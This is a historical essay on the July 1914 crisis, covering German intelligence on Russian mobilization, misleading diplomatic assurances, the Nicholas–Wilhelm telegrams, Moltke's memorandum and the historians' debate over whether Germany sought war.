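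The three corps commanders in East and West Prussia had been watching the border themselves and were not surprised by the news. One of them, Hermann von François, had made a long reconnaissance ride along the frontier. On the morning of 30 July he sent a coded private telegram from Memel to warn his wife, who was on holiday, that the "music" was about to start. Nicholas did not agree to general mobilization until that afternoon, so François must have been judging from the preparations or from his own expectations.

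Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, wanted physical proof of Russian mobilization. By later German accounts, he telephoned XX Corps headquarters at Allenstein, in East Prussia, at about 7 a.m. on 31 July. The corps chief of staff told him that the Russians had sealed the frontier and were said to have put up red mobilization posters on their side. Moltke asked him to get one. Call-up notices were public, so a poster would show that the order had gone out and that it applied on the German border.

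Shortly before noon a telegram from Pourtalès, the ambassador in St Petersburg, confirmed the Russian mobilization. Berlin had become certain in less than a day. Pourtalès had an easier task than the border officers, because by that morning the Russian authorities were announcing the mobilization in the streets of the capital. It remained unclear for longer who had ordered it. On 3 August Wenninger was still passing on a story that Grand Duke Nicholas, the tsar's cousin, had ordered the mobilization without the tsar's knowledge.

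### A mistaken picture of the Russian plan

The Germans also misjudged where the Russian armies would go after mobilization. On 1 August Wenninger sent Munich an estimate (printed by Dirr) that he said came from the best source. According to this estimate, Russia would form five armies of five corps each and send three armies, or fifteen corps, against Germany and two against Austria-Hungary. Germany would have only six or seven corps in the east, besides second-line troops.

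Mobilization Schedule 19A divided the armies the other way, with two against Germany and four against Austria-Hungary. Wenninger's source also expected the northern Russian armies to stay on the defensive and, if Germany attacked in strength, to retreat slowly toward St Petersburg as Russia had retreated before Napoleon in 1812. He cited as evidence the thousands of labourers hurriedly fortifying the capital. The Russians in fact planned to attack East Prussia.

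The estimate appears to derive from the Russian plan of 1910, which the staff in St Petersburg had revised in 1912. If Wenninger's source reflected what the General Staff believed, Berlin was overestimating how much of its army Russia was preparing to use against Germany, and expecting that part to attack later than it would.

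## The assurances and warnings exchanged between Berlin and St Petersburg

Between 26 and 30 July, German diplomats repeatedly asked the Russian government what it was doing, so they did not have to rely on frontier observers. Most of the answers were accurate if read narrowly, but at least one was false. During the same days, German officials gave conflicting accounts of which Russian measures would make Germany mobilize.

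Many of these exchanges appear in the "colour books", collections of documents that the warring governments published to justify themselves. The full title of *The German White-Book* (1914) includes the words "How Russia and her Ruler betrayed Germany's confidence". Describing the same conversations, a British official praised "the absolute openness of Russia's attitude from the beginning" in the preface to His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Collected Diplomatic Documents Relating to the Outbreak of the European War* (1915). Editors also altered or left out documents. Romberg's *Falsifications of the Russian orange book* (1923) printed what he presented as the real telegrams between Paris and St Petersburg. The most reliable documents are probably those that embarrass the government that published them.

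### What Russia told Germany

On 26 July Sazonov asked Sukhomlinov, the war minister, to reassure Eggeling, the German military attaché. Sukhomlinov gave his word of honour that Russia had issued no mobilization order. He said it was only making preparations and had not called up any reservists or requisitioned any horses. He added that Russia would mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts if Austria-Hungary crossed the Serbian border, but under no circumstances those facing Germany.

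Sukhomlinov was more accurate on the first point than Eggeling, who reported that day that Kiev and Odessa were already mobilizing. Sukhomlinov also admitted that preparations were under way.

Sukhomlinov was misleading about where Russia's military preparations were taking place. The Period Preparatory to War applied on the German frontier as well, but Eggeling could easily have concluded from the promise not to mobilize against Germany that nothing was happening there. Sukhomlinov also had no authority to make that promise, since only the emperor could order or rule out a mobilization. Two days later the General Staff sent out its warning order for general mobilization.

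On the afternoon of 29 July Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, gave Eggeling his own word of honour that, as of three o'clock, Russia had not called up a single man or horse anywhere. He said he could not answer for the future, but that the emperor wanted no mobilization on the German frontier. The assurance was misleading, because Nicholas had already signed the order for general mobilization. German writers later said Yanushkevich had the order in his pocket as he spoke, while Dobrorolsky said that he himself was taking it round the ministers for signature.

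Because nobody had yet sent the order, Yanushkevich could say that Russia was not mobilizing. But his claim about men and horses was probably false if the captured soldiers were right that two Russian regiments had reached war strength on 27 and 28 July. Eggeling, who had heard of reservists being called up in Warsaw and Vilna, told Berlin he thought Yanushkevich was trying to mislead him.

Also on 29 July, Sazonov "solemnly assured" Pourtalès, the German ambassador, that Russia was taking "no steps" against Germany. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg calls this "certainly untrue", and the captured Russian orders support him. The Russian chargé d'affaires in Berlin was more careful. According to his report in the Russian Government's *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), he told the German foreign minister that "whatever measures we might, perhaps have taken" were not directed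 against Germany. This was a claim about Russia's purpose, which German observers at the frontier could not check.

| Date | Assurance | What Russia was doing | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Sukhomlinov: preparations only, no mobilization order | Period Preparatory to War in force, including on the German frontier | True about the order, misleading about Germany |
| 29 July | Yanushkevich: no man or horse called up | General mobilization order signed but not sent | Misleading, and probably false in detail |
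| 29 July | Sazonov: no steps against Germany | Troops, fortresses and ports preparing opposite Germany | False |
| 29 July | Chargé in Berlin: no measures directed against Germany | The same preparations | A claim about purpose, hard to test |

### Sazonov's golden bridge

Sazonov also spoke more hopefully about a settlement. On 27 July he told Pourtalès that the powers should "build a golden bridge for Austria", meaning a way for it to back down without humiliation. He thought they could find a means of "giving Serbia her deserved lesson while sparing her sovereign rights".

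Sazonov's other telegrams that day were less accommodating. He told Russian ambassadors that Serbia's reply to the ultimatum was so moderate that he could not see what more Austria-Hungary could want, unless it was seeking a pretext for war. He wrote to his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg therefore suspects that the golden bridge may have been a tactic to keep Germany from acting while Russia got ready, though he adds that it is still unclear what Sazonov was prepared to offer.

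Sazonov had made at least one fairly specific proposal the day before. According to his own telegram, he suggested to the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that they privately redraft some of the ten demands. He pointed out that two demands would require changes to Serbia's press and association laws, which its parliament might refuse. Others, he said, could be the basis of an agreement with small changes, if Austria-Hungary could prove its accusations. He asked Berlin to recommend the idea in Vienna, but the German foreign minister replied that he could not advise Austria to give way.

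Sazonov's talk of a golden bridge therefore had some substance, though it would have given Russia useful time even if he was sincere. It made an impression in Berlin, where the foreign minister told the Russian chargé on 29 July that Pourtalès now found Sazonov more inclined to compromise.

### The German warnings

On 25 July Sir George Buchanan, the ambassador of friendly Britain, gave Sazonov his first clear warning about Germany, telling him that it "would probably declare war at once" if Russia mobilized.

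On 26 July the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, warned that "preparatory military measures on the part of Russia" would force Germany to mobilize its army, and that "mobilisation means war". The quotations follow the German government's published wording, which Helfferich reprints.

Taken literally, that threshold was very low. Russia had already begun preparatory measures when Bethmann wrote, and it continued them on 27 and 28 July, but Germany did not mobilize. Sazonov could reasonably have concluded that Bethmann did not mean exactly what he had written. The Russian government left this warning out of its collection, so a reader who relied on the collection would think Germany first threatened to mobilize on 29 July.

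On 27 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, set a different condition for German mobilization. The His Majesty's Stationery Office collection includes reports by the British and French ambassadors in Berlin of what he told each of them. He told the British ambassador that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south, but would have to if Russia mobilized in the north. He cautioned that Russia's system was so complicated that Germany might have difficulty telling where the mobilization was taking place, and that Germany would have to avoid being taken by surprise.

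Jules Cambon, the French ambassador, asked whether Germany would have to mobilize if Russia did so only on the Austrian frontier. Jagow said no and authorized him to tell Paris. Cambon's report does not include the caution about Russia's complicated system, so France, Russia's ally, received the more reassuring version.

Russian ministers had chosen the four districts on 24 July, so the idea of a partial mobilization did not come from Jagow, but he did seem to confirm its underlying assumption that Russia could threaten Austria-Hungary without bringing in Germany. Other Germans were telling the Russians the opposite. Eggeling had warned Sukhomlinov that Germany would see even a mobilization against Austria-Hungary as very threatening. Pourtalès repeatedly told Sazonov that such a measure was also aimed at Germany, because everyone knew of Germany's treaty obligations to its ally.

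Around midday on 29 July Sazonov informed Pourtalès that Russia had decided to mobilize against Austria-Hungary and would announce it within hours. Early that afternoon Bethmann sent Pourtalès a new warning for Sazonov that if Russia went on with its mobilization measures, Germany would have to mobilize, and a European war could then hardly be prevented. Bethmann made no exception for measures in the south.

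Bethmann's terms removed the distinction on which the partial mobilization rested. Jagow's terms had allowed Russia to mobilize thirteen corps in four districts while Germany stayed at peace, but now mobilizing those corps would lead Germany to mobilize too. Russia would then face Germany with its northern districts unprepared, as its generals had feared.

Bethmann had intended the warning to slow Russia's preparations, but Sazonov, in a telegram to Paris that the Russian government later printed, gave it as a reason to speed them up. He wrote that Germany had decided to mobilize if Russia did not stop its preparations, and that Russia, which could not comply, had to "hasten on our own military preparations" and assume that war was "probably inevitable".

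Sazonov made the German position sound slightly firmer than it was by presenting a statement about what Germany would have to do as a decision already taken. He was also writing for an ally whose help he needed, and the telegram thanked France for its promise of support. It is therefore better evidence of how he justified speeding up than of everything he was thinking. His claim that Russia had begun preparing only because Austria-Hungary had mobilized does not fit the dates. The first report of Austro-Hungarian mobilization in the Russian collection is dated 26 July, and Russia had started the Period Preparatory to War in the early hours of that day.

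Russian diplomats still took the warning seriously. On 30 July the Russian ambassador in London told Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, that it had changed Russia's relations with Germany and that Sazonov had given the only answer possible for a great power. Meanwhile, Bethmann had reacted to news of the partial mobilization by pressing Vienna to negotiate, so the measure was having some of the effect Sazonov had wanted.

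On 30 July, Cambon reminded Jagow of what Jagow had told him three days earlier. By Cambon's account, Jagow admitted saying it but said that the army's leaders were insisting on mobilization and that his words had not been a firm commitment.

The Germans were also inconsistent about what their own mobilization meant. At midnight on 31 July, Pourtalès told Sazonov that Germany would mobilize unless Russia demobilized against Austria-Hungary as well as Germany. When Sazonov asked whether this meant war, Pourtalès replied that it did not, but that they were very near it. Five days earlier, he had been instructed to say that German mobilization would mean war.

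### "Decided five days ago"

Nicholas II and Wilhelm II also telegraphed each other directly, in English, and their messages often crossed. On the night of 29 July, for example, Nicholas thanked Wilhelm for a quick answer, but Wilhelm had been answering an earlier telegram, not Nicholas's proposal to send the dispute to the arbitration court at The Hague.

The same telegram, sent at about 1.20 a.m. on 30 July, contained a sentence that caused much more trouble. Daily Kos' *Countdown to World War I July 30 1914* (2014), a blog post, quotes its opening as "The military measures which have now come into force were decided five days ago". Nicholas added that they were a defence against Austria's preparations, and that he hoped they would not interfere with Wilhelm's mediation.

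He was almost certainly referring to the partial mobilization. That order had gone out around midnight, a little over an hour before, which fits the phrase "now come into force". The council at Krasnoe Selo had agreed to it in principle five days earlier, on 25 July, on condition that Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. The French account of the council that Helfferich reprints adds that Sazonov could go on negotiating even if the Austrians took Belgrade.

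Nicholas could also have meant the Period Preparatory to War, which began the day after that council. But it had already been in force for four days, so "now" would be an odd word to use.

Nicholas mentioned the decision and the order in one sentence and left out the conditions and the delay between them. A reader who did not know about the council could easily think that the measures themselves were five days old, as Wilhelm did. According to Daily Kos' *WWI The Death of Peace XVI Emperors Talk Men March*, he concluded that Germany was nearly a week behind and said, "Then I must mobilize too". He also thought that Nicholas had tricked him by asking for help.

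Better evidence of Wilhelm's misunderstanding comes from notes he wrote that morning, in English, on a cutting from the *Morning Post*. They appear in *Vom Eintreffen der serbischen Antwortnote in Berlin bis zum Bekanntwerden der russischen* (1919), a volume of German diplomatic documents. He wrote that Berlin had tried to mediate at the tsar's request, but that the tsar "silently had already mobilised before the appeal". He said this made Germany's work as mediator "illusory". Bethmann and Jagow saw the notes that day.

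Wilhelm had the order of events wrong. Nicholas's appeal reached him in the early hours of 29 July, almost a day before Russia ordered its partial mobilization. Wilhelm was right in a looser sense, because Russia had begun military preparations, including some on the German frontier, three days before the appeal. But he was now treating these preparations as a mobilization, although Russia had not called up its reservists for them.

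Wilhelm may have seen his mistake by the next day, or his officials may have corrected it. On 31 July he telegraphed Nicholas that Russia had mobilized against Austria-Hungary "while this action was proceeding", meaning during the mediation and not before it. The German Foreign Office later published the draft with its changes. An official named Wedel had written that the mediation was "still going on", and Wilhelm himself changed the words to "proceeding", so he had read the phrase closely. He still called his mediation "almost illusory".

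The corrected chronology mattered less because Wilhelm had a new complaint by then. In the draft, he changed the description of Russia's war preparations from "near my Eastern frontier" to "on my Eastern frontier", and added that Russia "can well afford to await the result of my mediation".

Nicholas does not seem to have been trying to deceive Wilhelm, since a ruler hiding an early mobilization would hardly have volunteered the date of the decision. The sentence did damage because it was candid but incomplete, and because it arrived when the German government already had reason to distrust what Russian ministers and generals were saying.

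### Paris and Berlin on 30 July

In reply to Sazonov's telegram about hastening preparations, the French urged Russia to say that it was slowing its military preparations in the interest of peace, while in fact continuing them, according to a report by the Russian ambassador in Paris that Trachtenberg cites. Adolphe Messimy, the French war minister, made the suggestion and also recommended avoiding large troop movements by rail.

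The French government published a milder message from the same day, asking Russia not to take any step that might give Germany a pretext to mobilize. The two messages do not necessarily contradict each other, since a Russian minister could have followed the published advice by limiting military preparations or by concealing more of them, and Messimy explained how to conceal them.

Russia ordered general mobilization that evening rather than announce the slowdown he had suggested. His advice is good evidence that a French minister was willing to mislead Germany, but it cannot explain what the Russians had told Eggeling and Pourtalès over the previous four days.

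Sazonov made Germany a conditional offer on 30 July, before the order for general mobilization went out. Russia would stop its military preparations if Austria-Hungary recognized that its quarrel with Serbia concerned Europe and dropped the demands that violated Serbian sovereignty. Jagow replied that Austria-Hungary could not possibly accept. Sazonov revised the offer after British suggestions and sent it to the ambassadors on 31 July. It asked Austria-Hungary only to halt its advance and let the great powers consider what Serbia should do. But by then Russia was mobilizing its whole army, and Sazonov no longer promised to stop preparing, only that Russia would "maintain her waiting attitude".

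With the first offer, Sazonov told his ambassadors that he could not let talks continue just so that Germany and Austria "may gain time for their military preparations". That morning, Wilhelm suspected Nicholas of using talks to gain time for Russia's preparations.

That afternoon the *Lokal-Anzeiger*, a Berlin newspaper, issued news sheets falsely announcing that Germany had mobilized its army and navy. Sergei Sverbeev, the Russian ambassador, telegraphed the report to St Petersburg. Jagow then telephoned him to deny it. He said that the sheets had been printed in advance to be ready for any event, and that the authorities had confiscated them. Sverbeev sent a correction, and the Russian government published both telegrams.

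Officials at the German Foreign Office soon treated this as the cause of the disaster. Count Lerchenfeld, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, wrote on 31 July that they blamed Sverbeev for reporting the story without checking it. They also assumed his correction had been inadequate, because he would not have wanted to admit his mistake plainly.

The timing makes this unlikely. Nicholas agreed to general mobilization that afternoon, so to influence the decision, Sverbeev's telegram would have had to reach the palace very soon after the sheets went on sale. An urgent diplomatic telegram could take much longer. The Russian ambassador in Paris complained that one sent from there a few days earlier, at eleven in the morning, had not arrived until six, though he suspected the Austrian telegraph office of delaying it.

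The Russian government also did not use the false report in its own defence. Its statement of 2 August explained why it had extended "our precautionary military measures", a phrase that covered the general mobilization. It cited the failure of its peace proposals, the renewed shelling of Belgrade and Austria-Hungary's general mobilization. A false announcement of German mobilization would have been a stronger excuse than any of these if the ministers had acted on it.

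One of the reasons they gave, that Austria-Hungary had ordered general mobilization first, was false. Austria-Hungary did so on 31 July, the day after Russia. The French government put the same false sequence into a telegram from its ambassador in St Petersburg, which it printed as number 118 in its Livre jaune. *Le télégramme n° 118 du Livre jaune (décembre 1914)* (2012) examines whether such lies changed the course of history or merely accompanied it. The altered telegram came too late to affect anyone's decision in July, but it hid from wartime readers that Russia had ordered general mobilization first.

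## How Berlin interpreted the preparations and chose war

For most of July 1914, German leaders expected Russia to threaten and then back down, as it had in 1909. By the end of the month, they treated each further day of Russian preparation as a day lost for Germany. They changed their minds at different times, and some had never assumed Russia was bluffing.

### Who expected Russia to back down

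Arthur Zimmermann, the under-secretary at the German Foreign Office, sounded the most confident. A Bavarian diplomat reported on 18 July that Zimmermann thought the Russians liked to bluff and were slow to go to war for others. Yet Stephen Schuker notes in the forum by Jervis and colleagues that early in the month Zimmermann had apparently put the chance of a general war at 90 per cent. Either he had changed his mind within a fortnight or he was telling listeners different things.

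On 18 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, wrote to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, that Russia was not ready to strike but would be in a few years. Jagow reasoned that Russia would therefore want to avoid war now and that Austria-Hungary could probably fight Serbia alone. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but "if the opportunity offers itself, we must not recoil".

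The German historian Fritz Fischer read Jagow's letter to Lichnowsky as a case for preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg objects that Fischer reversed Jagow's argument, while Schuker finds Fischer's summary fair. Trachtenberg omits the sentence about not recoiling, which best supports Fischer's reading. Jagow seems to have expected Russia to give way and to have been willing to fight if it did not. Lichnowsky replied that Russia had no motive to attack Germany, and that nobody could keep the war local once fighting began.

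Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was less sure of the outcome. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) calls his policy a "calculated risk". He backed a local war in the Balkans and accepted that it might grow into a war with Russia and France, because he hoped the crisis would split the Entente of Russia, France and Britain. About a week before Russia mobilized, he said that if war came, it would be because Russia mobilized in anger before anyone could negotiate, and that Germany would then have to strike at once. Even on 30 July, another Bavarian diplomat found him unsure whether the Russian and French measures were a "simple bluff".

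On the morning of 30 July, Wilhelm II thought Nicholas had tricked him into mediating while Russia got ahead in its military preparations. In a long note on a dispatch of the same day, he instead blamed Britain, writing that "the net has been suddenly thrown over our head".

Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had the least need to revise his expectations, because his war plan had always assumed that Russia would fight. On 26 July, the day Russia began the Period Preparatory to War, he drafted a demand that Belgium let German troops march through, according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*. The false report about Kiev and Odessa left St Petersburg that same day, but Russia's partial mobilization was still more than three days away. Even if the draft was a precaution, Moltke was preparing to invade Belgium before Russia had mobilized anyone.

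### Moltke's memorandum

Moltke explained his thinking in a memorandum to Bethmann dated 29 July, though Trachtenberg says Moltke wrote it the day before. The contents fit the earlier date, because Moltke describes Russia as only preparing to mobilize, and Sazonov told the German ambassador around midday on the 29th that the decision had been made. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) argued in steps, some much sounder than others.

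He began by calling the quarrel a private one between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which only Russian interference had made dangerous. German leaders had expected that interference for over a year. On 10 February 1913 Bethmann wrote to Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, that Russia could hardly stand by during an attack on Serbia without losing immense prestige. On the same day Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that a European war must come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs".

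Moltke's figures were mostly accurate. He wrote that Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight corps, just enough to punish Serbia, while Russia was preparing to mobilize twelve in the Kiev, Odessa and Moscow districts and taking similar steps opposite Germany and on the Baltic. The Austrian figure was correct, whereas Russian intelligence believed it was thirteen. He undercounted the Russian corps by one and left out the Kazan district. He did not repeat his staff's mistaken report of 27 July that Kiev and Odessa were already mobilizing.

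His argument then depended on a chain of mobilizations. If Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, it would have to mobilize the other half of its army to protect itself against Russia. A clash with Russia would then be "inevitable", and Germany's treaty with Austria-Hungary would oblige Germany to join in.

Moltke's memorandum was weakest here, because he presented a forecast about Russian behaviour as if it followed from the treaties. The treaty of 1879 obliged Germany to help if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, but armies facing each other across a border did not amount to an attack. Both empires had kept extra troops near their common border through the winter of 1912–13 without fighting. Sazonov told the German ambassador on 29 July that Russian troops could stand mobilized for weeks without crossing the border, though Moltke had some reason to doubt this. In *The First World War*, Rauchensteiner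 comes close to accepting Moltke's logic when he writes of an "alliance automatism" in which one step always led to the next.

Once Germany mobilized, Moltke continued, Russia would mobilize its remaining districts and claim to be the victim, and France would have to support Russia. France did have obligations to Russia, but Moltke did not mention that Germany no longer had a plan for fighting in the east alone and would attack France whatever France did. A reader of the memorandum would conclude that the treaty with Russia would bring France into the war, when the German army's plan would do so anyway.

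Moltke also accused Russia of cunning. He wrote that by insisting it had not mobilized or called up any reservists, Russia had been able to prepare so thoroughly that it could advance "just a few days after announcing mobilization". His complaint about the assurances was partly fair, but his estimate was badly wrong for the main armies. The Russian staff expected to need about two weeks, and the early preparations had probably saved a day or two. Only the frontier cavalry could have moved within days. Moltke still went ahead with his plan to spend about forty days defeating France, which was already hopeless if he really believed that whole Russian armies could attack so soon.

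Moltke added that France seemed to be preparing too, and that the two allies were clearly acting together. France had taken some precautions since the weekend of 25–26 July, but he gave no evidence of coordination. France did not have an accurate picture of what Russia was doing, since its attaché had also reported that Kiev and Odessa were mobilizing.

Moltke's request was fairly modest. He wanted to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk war, because, he said, Germany's military position was getting worse "by the day". It was getting worse, but more slowly than he claimed.

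In the English text, the editors' summary of Moltke's memorandum describes him as pushing for "preemptive" mobilization. In the German version, *Intervention der Armee anlässlich der Julikrise* (1914), the summary uses "präventive", which suggests preventive. The English word fits better because the memorandum is about losing days. Moltke had worried for years about how strong Russia would be by 1917, but he did not mention it here, perhaps because an argument about the coming week was more likely to persuade Bethmann.

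### Bethmann's turn on the night of 29–30 July

For more than three weeks Bethmann had encouraged Austria-Hungary to act, but at 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that it accept a negotiated settlement. He wrote that Germany would not let Vienna drag it "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration".

Trachtenberg thinks the Germans held to their policy of a local war as long as they believed Russia was bluffing, and that news of Russia's partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary led Bethmann to abandon it. Other historians give more weight to a warning from Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, who told Lichnowsky on 29 July that Britain would probably intervene if a continental war broke out.

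The arrival times are consistent with either explanation. Around midday on the 29th, Sazonov told the German ambassador about the partial mobilization, so Berlin could have known by late afternoon. Lichnowsky's telegram about Grey's warning reached the Foreign Office shortly after nine that evening. Bethmann had several hours to consider both reports before he wrote to Vienna.

Bethmann's behaviour that evening suggests that the news of Russia's partial mobilization had not persuaded him to abandon the gamble. Apparently before he had read Lichnowsky's telegram, he asked the British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen, to promise British neutrality, and offered in return to take no French territory in Europe. He was still bargaining over the terms of a war with France. Goschen's report is in the British government's collection of diplomatic documents.

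Bethmann's message to Vienna also suggests Grey's influence, because it largely passed on Grey's offer. Along with his warning, Grey had said that if Austria-Hungary accepted mediation, he could obtain "every possible satisfaction" for it, and Serbia would be punished with Russia's consent. Oxford University Press (2014) describes Bethmann's directive as telling Vienna that mediation, with guarantees of Serbia's good behaviour, would let it achieve its aims "without unleashing a world war".

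Grey's telegram therefore probably explains when Bethmann changed course and what he asked for. But Grey was warning about a continental war, which Russia's partial mobilization had made much more likely. Without the mobilization, Bethmann could have kept hoping that the war would stay in the Balkans.

The German ambassador presented the directive to a "pale and silent" Berchtold over breakfast. Berchtold then told the Russians that he was ready to talk "amicably and confidentially" but would not yield on any point in the note to Serbia. Austria-Hungary's ambassador assured Vienna that the partial mobilization was a bluff, because Sazonov dreaded war. Sazonov had wanted to frighten Vienna without alarming Berlin, but he had alarmed Berlin and had done little to frighten Vienna.

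### The decisions of 30 July to 1 August

On 30 July Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that "control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". He also said that Russia's mobilization was not like a western one, and that its troops might stand ready for weeks. Fischer quoted the second remark as an admission that Russia's *general* mobilization did not mean war. Trachtenberg shows that Bethmann was repeating Sazonov's explanation of the *partial* mobilization, and that Berlin did not yet know of the general one. This is a serious error in Fischer's argument, because a week earlier Bethmann had said that Germany would have to strike as soon as Russia mobilized.

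At about four that afternoon the General Staff noted a lull in Russian and French preparations. A few hours later Moltke and Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, pressed Bethmann to proclaim the state of imminent danger of war. Bethmann promised them a decision by noon the next day.

The generals obtained this deadline without firm news of Russian general mobilization. If they had been responding only to the latest intelligence, the lull should have made them more patient. They could reasonably have answered that Russia was still mobilizing thirteen corps against their ally despite the pause in other measures.

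Bethmann was also yielding. Late that night he told his ambassador in Vienna to hold back a further appeal for mediation. In an unsent draft explanation, later printed in the German Foreign Office's document collection, he wrote that the General Staff had just informed him that the neighbours' preparations, especially in the east, called for a quick decision. The draft is the most direct evidence that Russian preparations influenced the chancellor before Berlin had confirmed the general mobilization, although he was hearing about them from generals who wanted him to act.

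That same night Moltke told his adjutant that the war would become a world war, that Britain would join in, and that nobody knew how it would end. By the adjutant's account, Moltke was in tears. He was already speaking of the war as certain hours before he asked for a Russian mobilization poster as proof.

The next morning in St Petersburg, the German ambassador stormed into the Russian Foreign Ministry holding one of the red posters, according to Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*. His telegram confirming the mobilization reached Berlin shortly before noon, as Bethmann's deadline was running out. The table shows which German steps came before the telegram.

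| Date | German step | Before or after firm news of Russian general mobilization |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Moltke drafts the demand to Belgium | Before |
| 29 July | Bethmann warns Russia that continued mobilization measures will make Germany mobilize | Before |
| 30 July, 3 a.m. | Bethmann presses Vienna to negotiate | Before |
| 30 July, evening | The generals obtain a promise of a decision by noon | Before |
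| 30 July, late evening | Bethmann holds back a further appeal to Vienna | Before |
| 31 July, early afternoon | Germany proclaims the state of imminent danger of war | After |
| 31 July, afternoon | Germany sends Russia a twelve-hour ultimatum | After |
| 1 August | Germany mobilizes and declares war on Russia | After |

Germany took the steps that publicly committed it to war only after the news, but the pressure to take them had built up beforehand. The state of imminent danger was Germany's closest equivalent to the Period Preparatory to War, so the generals were demanding roughly what Russia had done five days earlier. The German measure was more dangerous because German mobilization led straight to an attack.

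On 31 July Grey went further than before, promising that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have "nothing more to do with the consequences". The Italian historian Luigi Albertini thought Grey had probably not yet drafted this message when Berlin learned of the Russian general mobilization.

Russia did not answer the ultimatum. The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War* reports that German officials told Goschen that Germany's advantage over the more numerous Russians was speed, so it could not allow them time to bring up their masses of troops. The officials were now using Moltke's argument about losing time to justify a declaration of war.

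### Whether German leaders wanted the war

Fischer argued that the German government decided in early July to use the Sarajevo murders to start a continental war. On this view, Russia's mobilization was a welcome excuse because it let Bethmann present the war as defensive to the Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, and perhaps to Britain.

On 31 July General von Wenninger, the Bavarian military representative, saw "beaming faces everywhere" at the War Ministry in Berlin. Admiral Georg von Müller, the head of the emperor's naval cabinet, wrote that the government had "managed brilliantly to make us appear the attacked". After a meeting in December 1912, Müller had already complained in his diary that Moltke wanted war but had not drawn the logical conclusion, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum that would start the war "with right on our side". *Beginning the Great War*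 (Cambridge University Press, 2014) includes the argument that the same leaders carried out a plan to that end in 1914.

Müller's idea resembles the ultimatum of 31 July, but he was complaining that nobody had adopted it. He thought the 1912 meeting had produced almost nothing. Trachtenberg points out that happy officers are also weak evidence of a plan. The Russian military attaché in Paris saw "unconcealed joy" in the French General Staff on 30 July, and few historians conclude from this that France started the war.

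Dale Copeland, a political scientist, makes a more careful case in the forum by Jervis and colleagues. He asks how Germany ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

| Rank | Germany's preferences in Trachtenberg's account, as Copeland states it | Germany's preferences according to Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local war in the Balkans | Continental war with its ally's support |
| 2 | Negotiated peace | Local war in the Balkans |
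| 3 | Things stay as they are | Negotiated peace |
| 4 | Continental war with its ally's support | Things stay as they are |
| 5 | Continental war without its ally's support | Continental war without its ally's support |

If Trachtenberg's ranking is right, Germany was risking war, and a convincing Russian threat might have made it stop. Copeland's ranking implies that no Russian signal could have deterred Germany, because it preferred the war.

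Copeland relies heavily on two comments that Bethmann made to his assistant, Kurt Riezler. On 6 July Bethmann said that action against Serbia could lead to a world war, and that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows". Copeland takes this to mean that general war was necessary, but Bethmann sounds at least as frightened of the war as of Russia. Two days later he said that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting the Entente. Copeland reads "still" as proof that a local war was only the second-best result. The word is weak evidence for this, since people also use it to mention the benefits of an outcome they would be happy with.

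Copeland is more persuasive about the last two days. Bethmann's ultimatum threatened Russia with German mobilization but did not say that a declaration of war would follow. Germany then declared war on Russia weeks before it expected any serious fighting in the east. Bethmann told his angry generals that international law required the declaration, but this explanation is hard to believe because his government was about to invade neutral Belgium. Copeland concludes that Bethmann wanted to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching an agreement.

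That is possible, but the declaration of war fits badly with another part of his argument. A government that had worked for weeks to look like the victim would have done better to mobilize and wait for Russia to act. The decision may show how confused Berlin was by then.

Copeland also quotes Moltke's reaction on 1 August, when Wilhelm tried to halt the advance in the west after the mistaken report of a British offer. Moltke protested that the army would fall into disarray and added, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well". The remark is good evidence that Moltke did not want peace once his army was moving, but much weaker evidence of what Bethmann had wanted four weeks earlier. Copeland also cites a German official who supposedly admitted that Berlin's only fear was that Russia would accept the ultimatum. That story went from the official to a neutral diplomat and then to the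 British ambassador in St Petersburg, who published it in 1923.

The crisis of 1912–13 is a better test. Russia also strengthened its forces against Austria-Hungary then, but Germany did not mobilize and told Vienna to hold back. Copeland argues that Germany was not ready for war in 1912 but was by 1914. If so, Germany responded differently to a similar signal because its policy had changed. But the signals were only roughly similar. In 1912 Russia kept conscripts in service and moved some cavalry, while in 1914 it also made preparations opposite Germany and then mobilized four districts. Austria-Hungary also had not declared war on anyone in 1912.

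Trachtenberg accepts that fear of future Russian power influenced German policy, but he objects that Fischer hardly mentions the measures Russia took before its general mobilization. This omission makes the German generals seem to push for war without any apparent prompting. Trumpener, in *War Premeditated?*, thought that what the German army knew about those measures made the pressure from Moltke and Falkenhayn somewhat more understandable. Trachtenberg adds that military preparations can convince an opponent either that it must negotiate or that the other side is so hostile that it had better fight now. He thinks Bethmann felt both effects on the night of 29–30 July.

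Schuker replies that Russia's mobilization was defensive and that Russia could always have called it off. He argues that Bethmann deliberately risked war and did not shrink from it when it came. His best source is a letter Riezler wrote to his fiancée on 22 August 1914. Riezler told her that the war was not exactly intended, but that the government had taken it into account and it had "broken out at the most favorable moment". Riezler admired Bethmann and was writing privately within weeks of the events, so he had little reason to make Bethmann look guilty.

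In 1918 Bethmann said that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", because the army had told him that Germany could still fight without losing, but would not be able to in two years' time. He also believed that "all nations are guilty" and that Germany bore a large part of the blame, according to the publisher's extract from *The Illusion of Limited War*.

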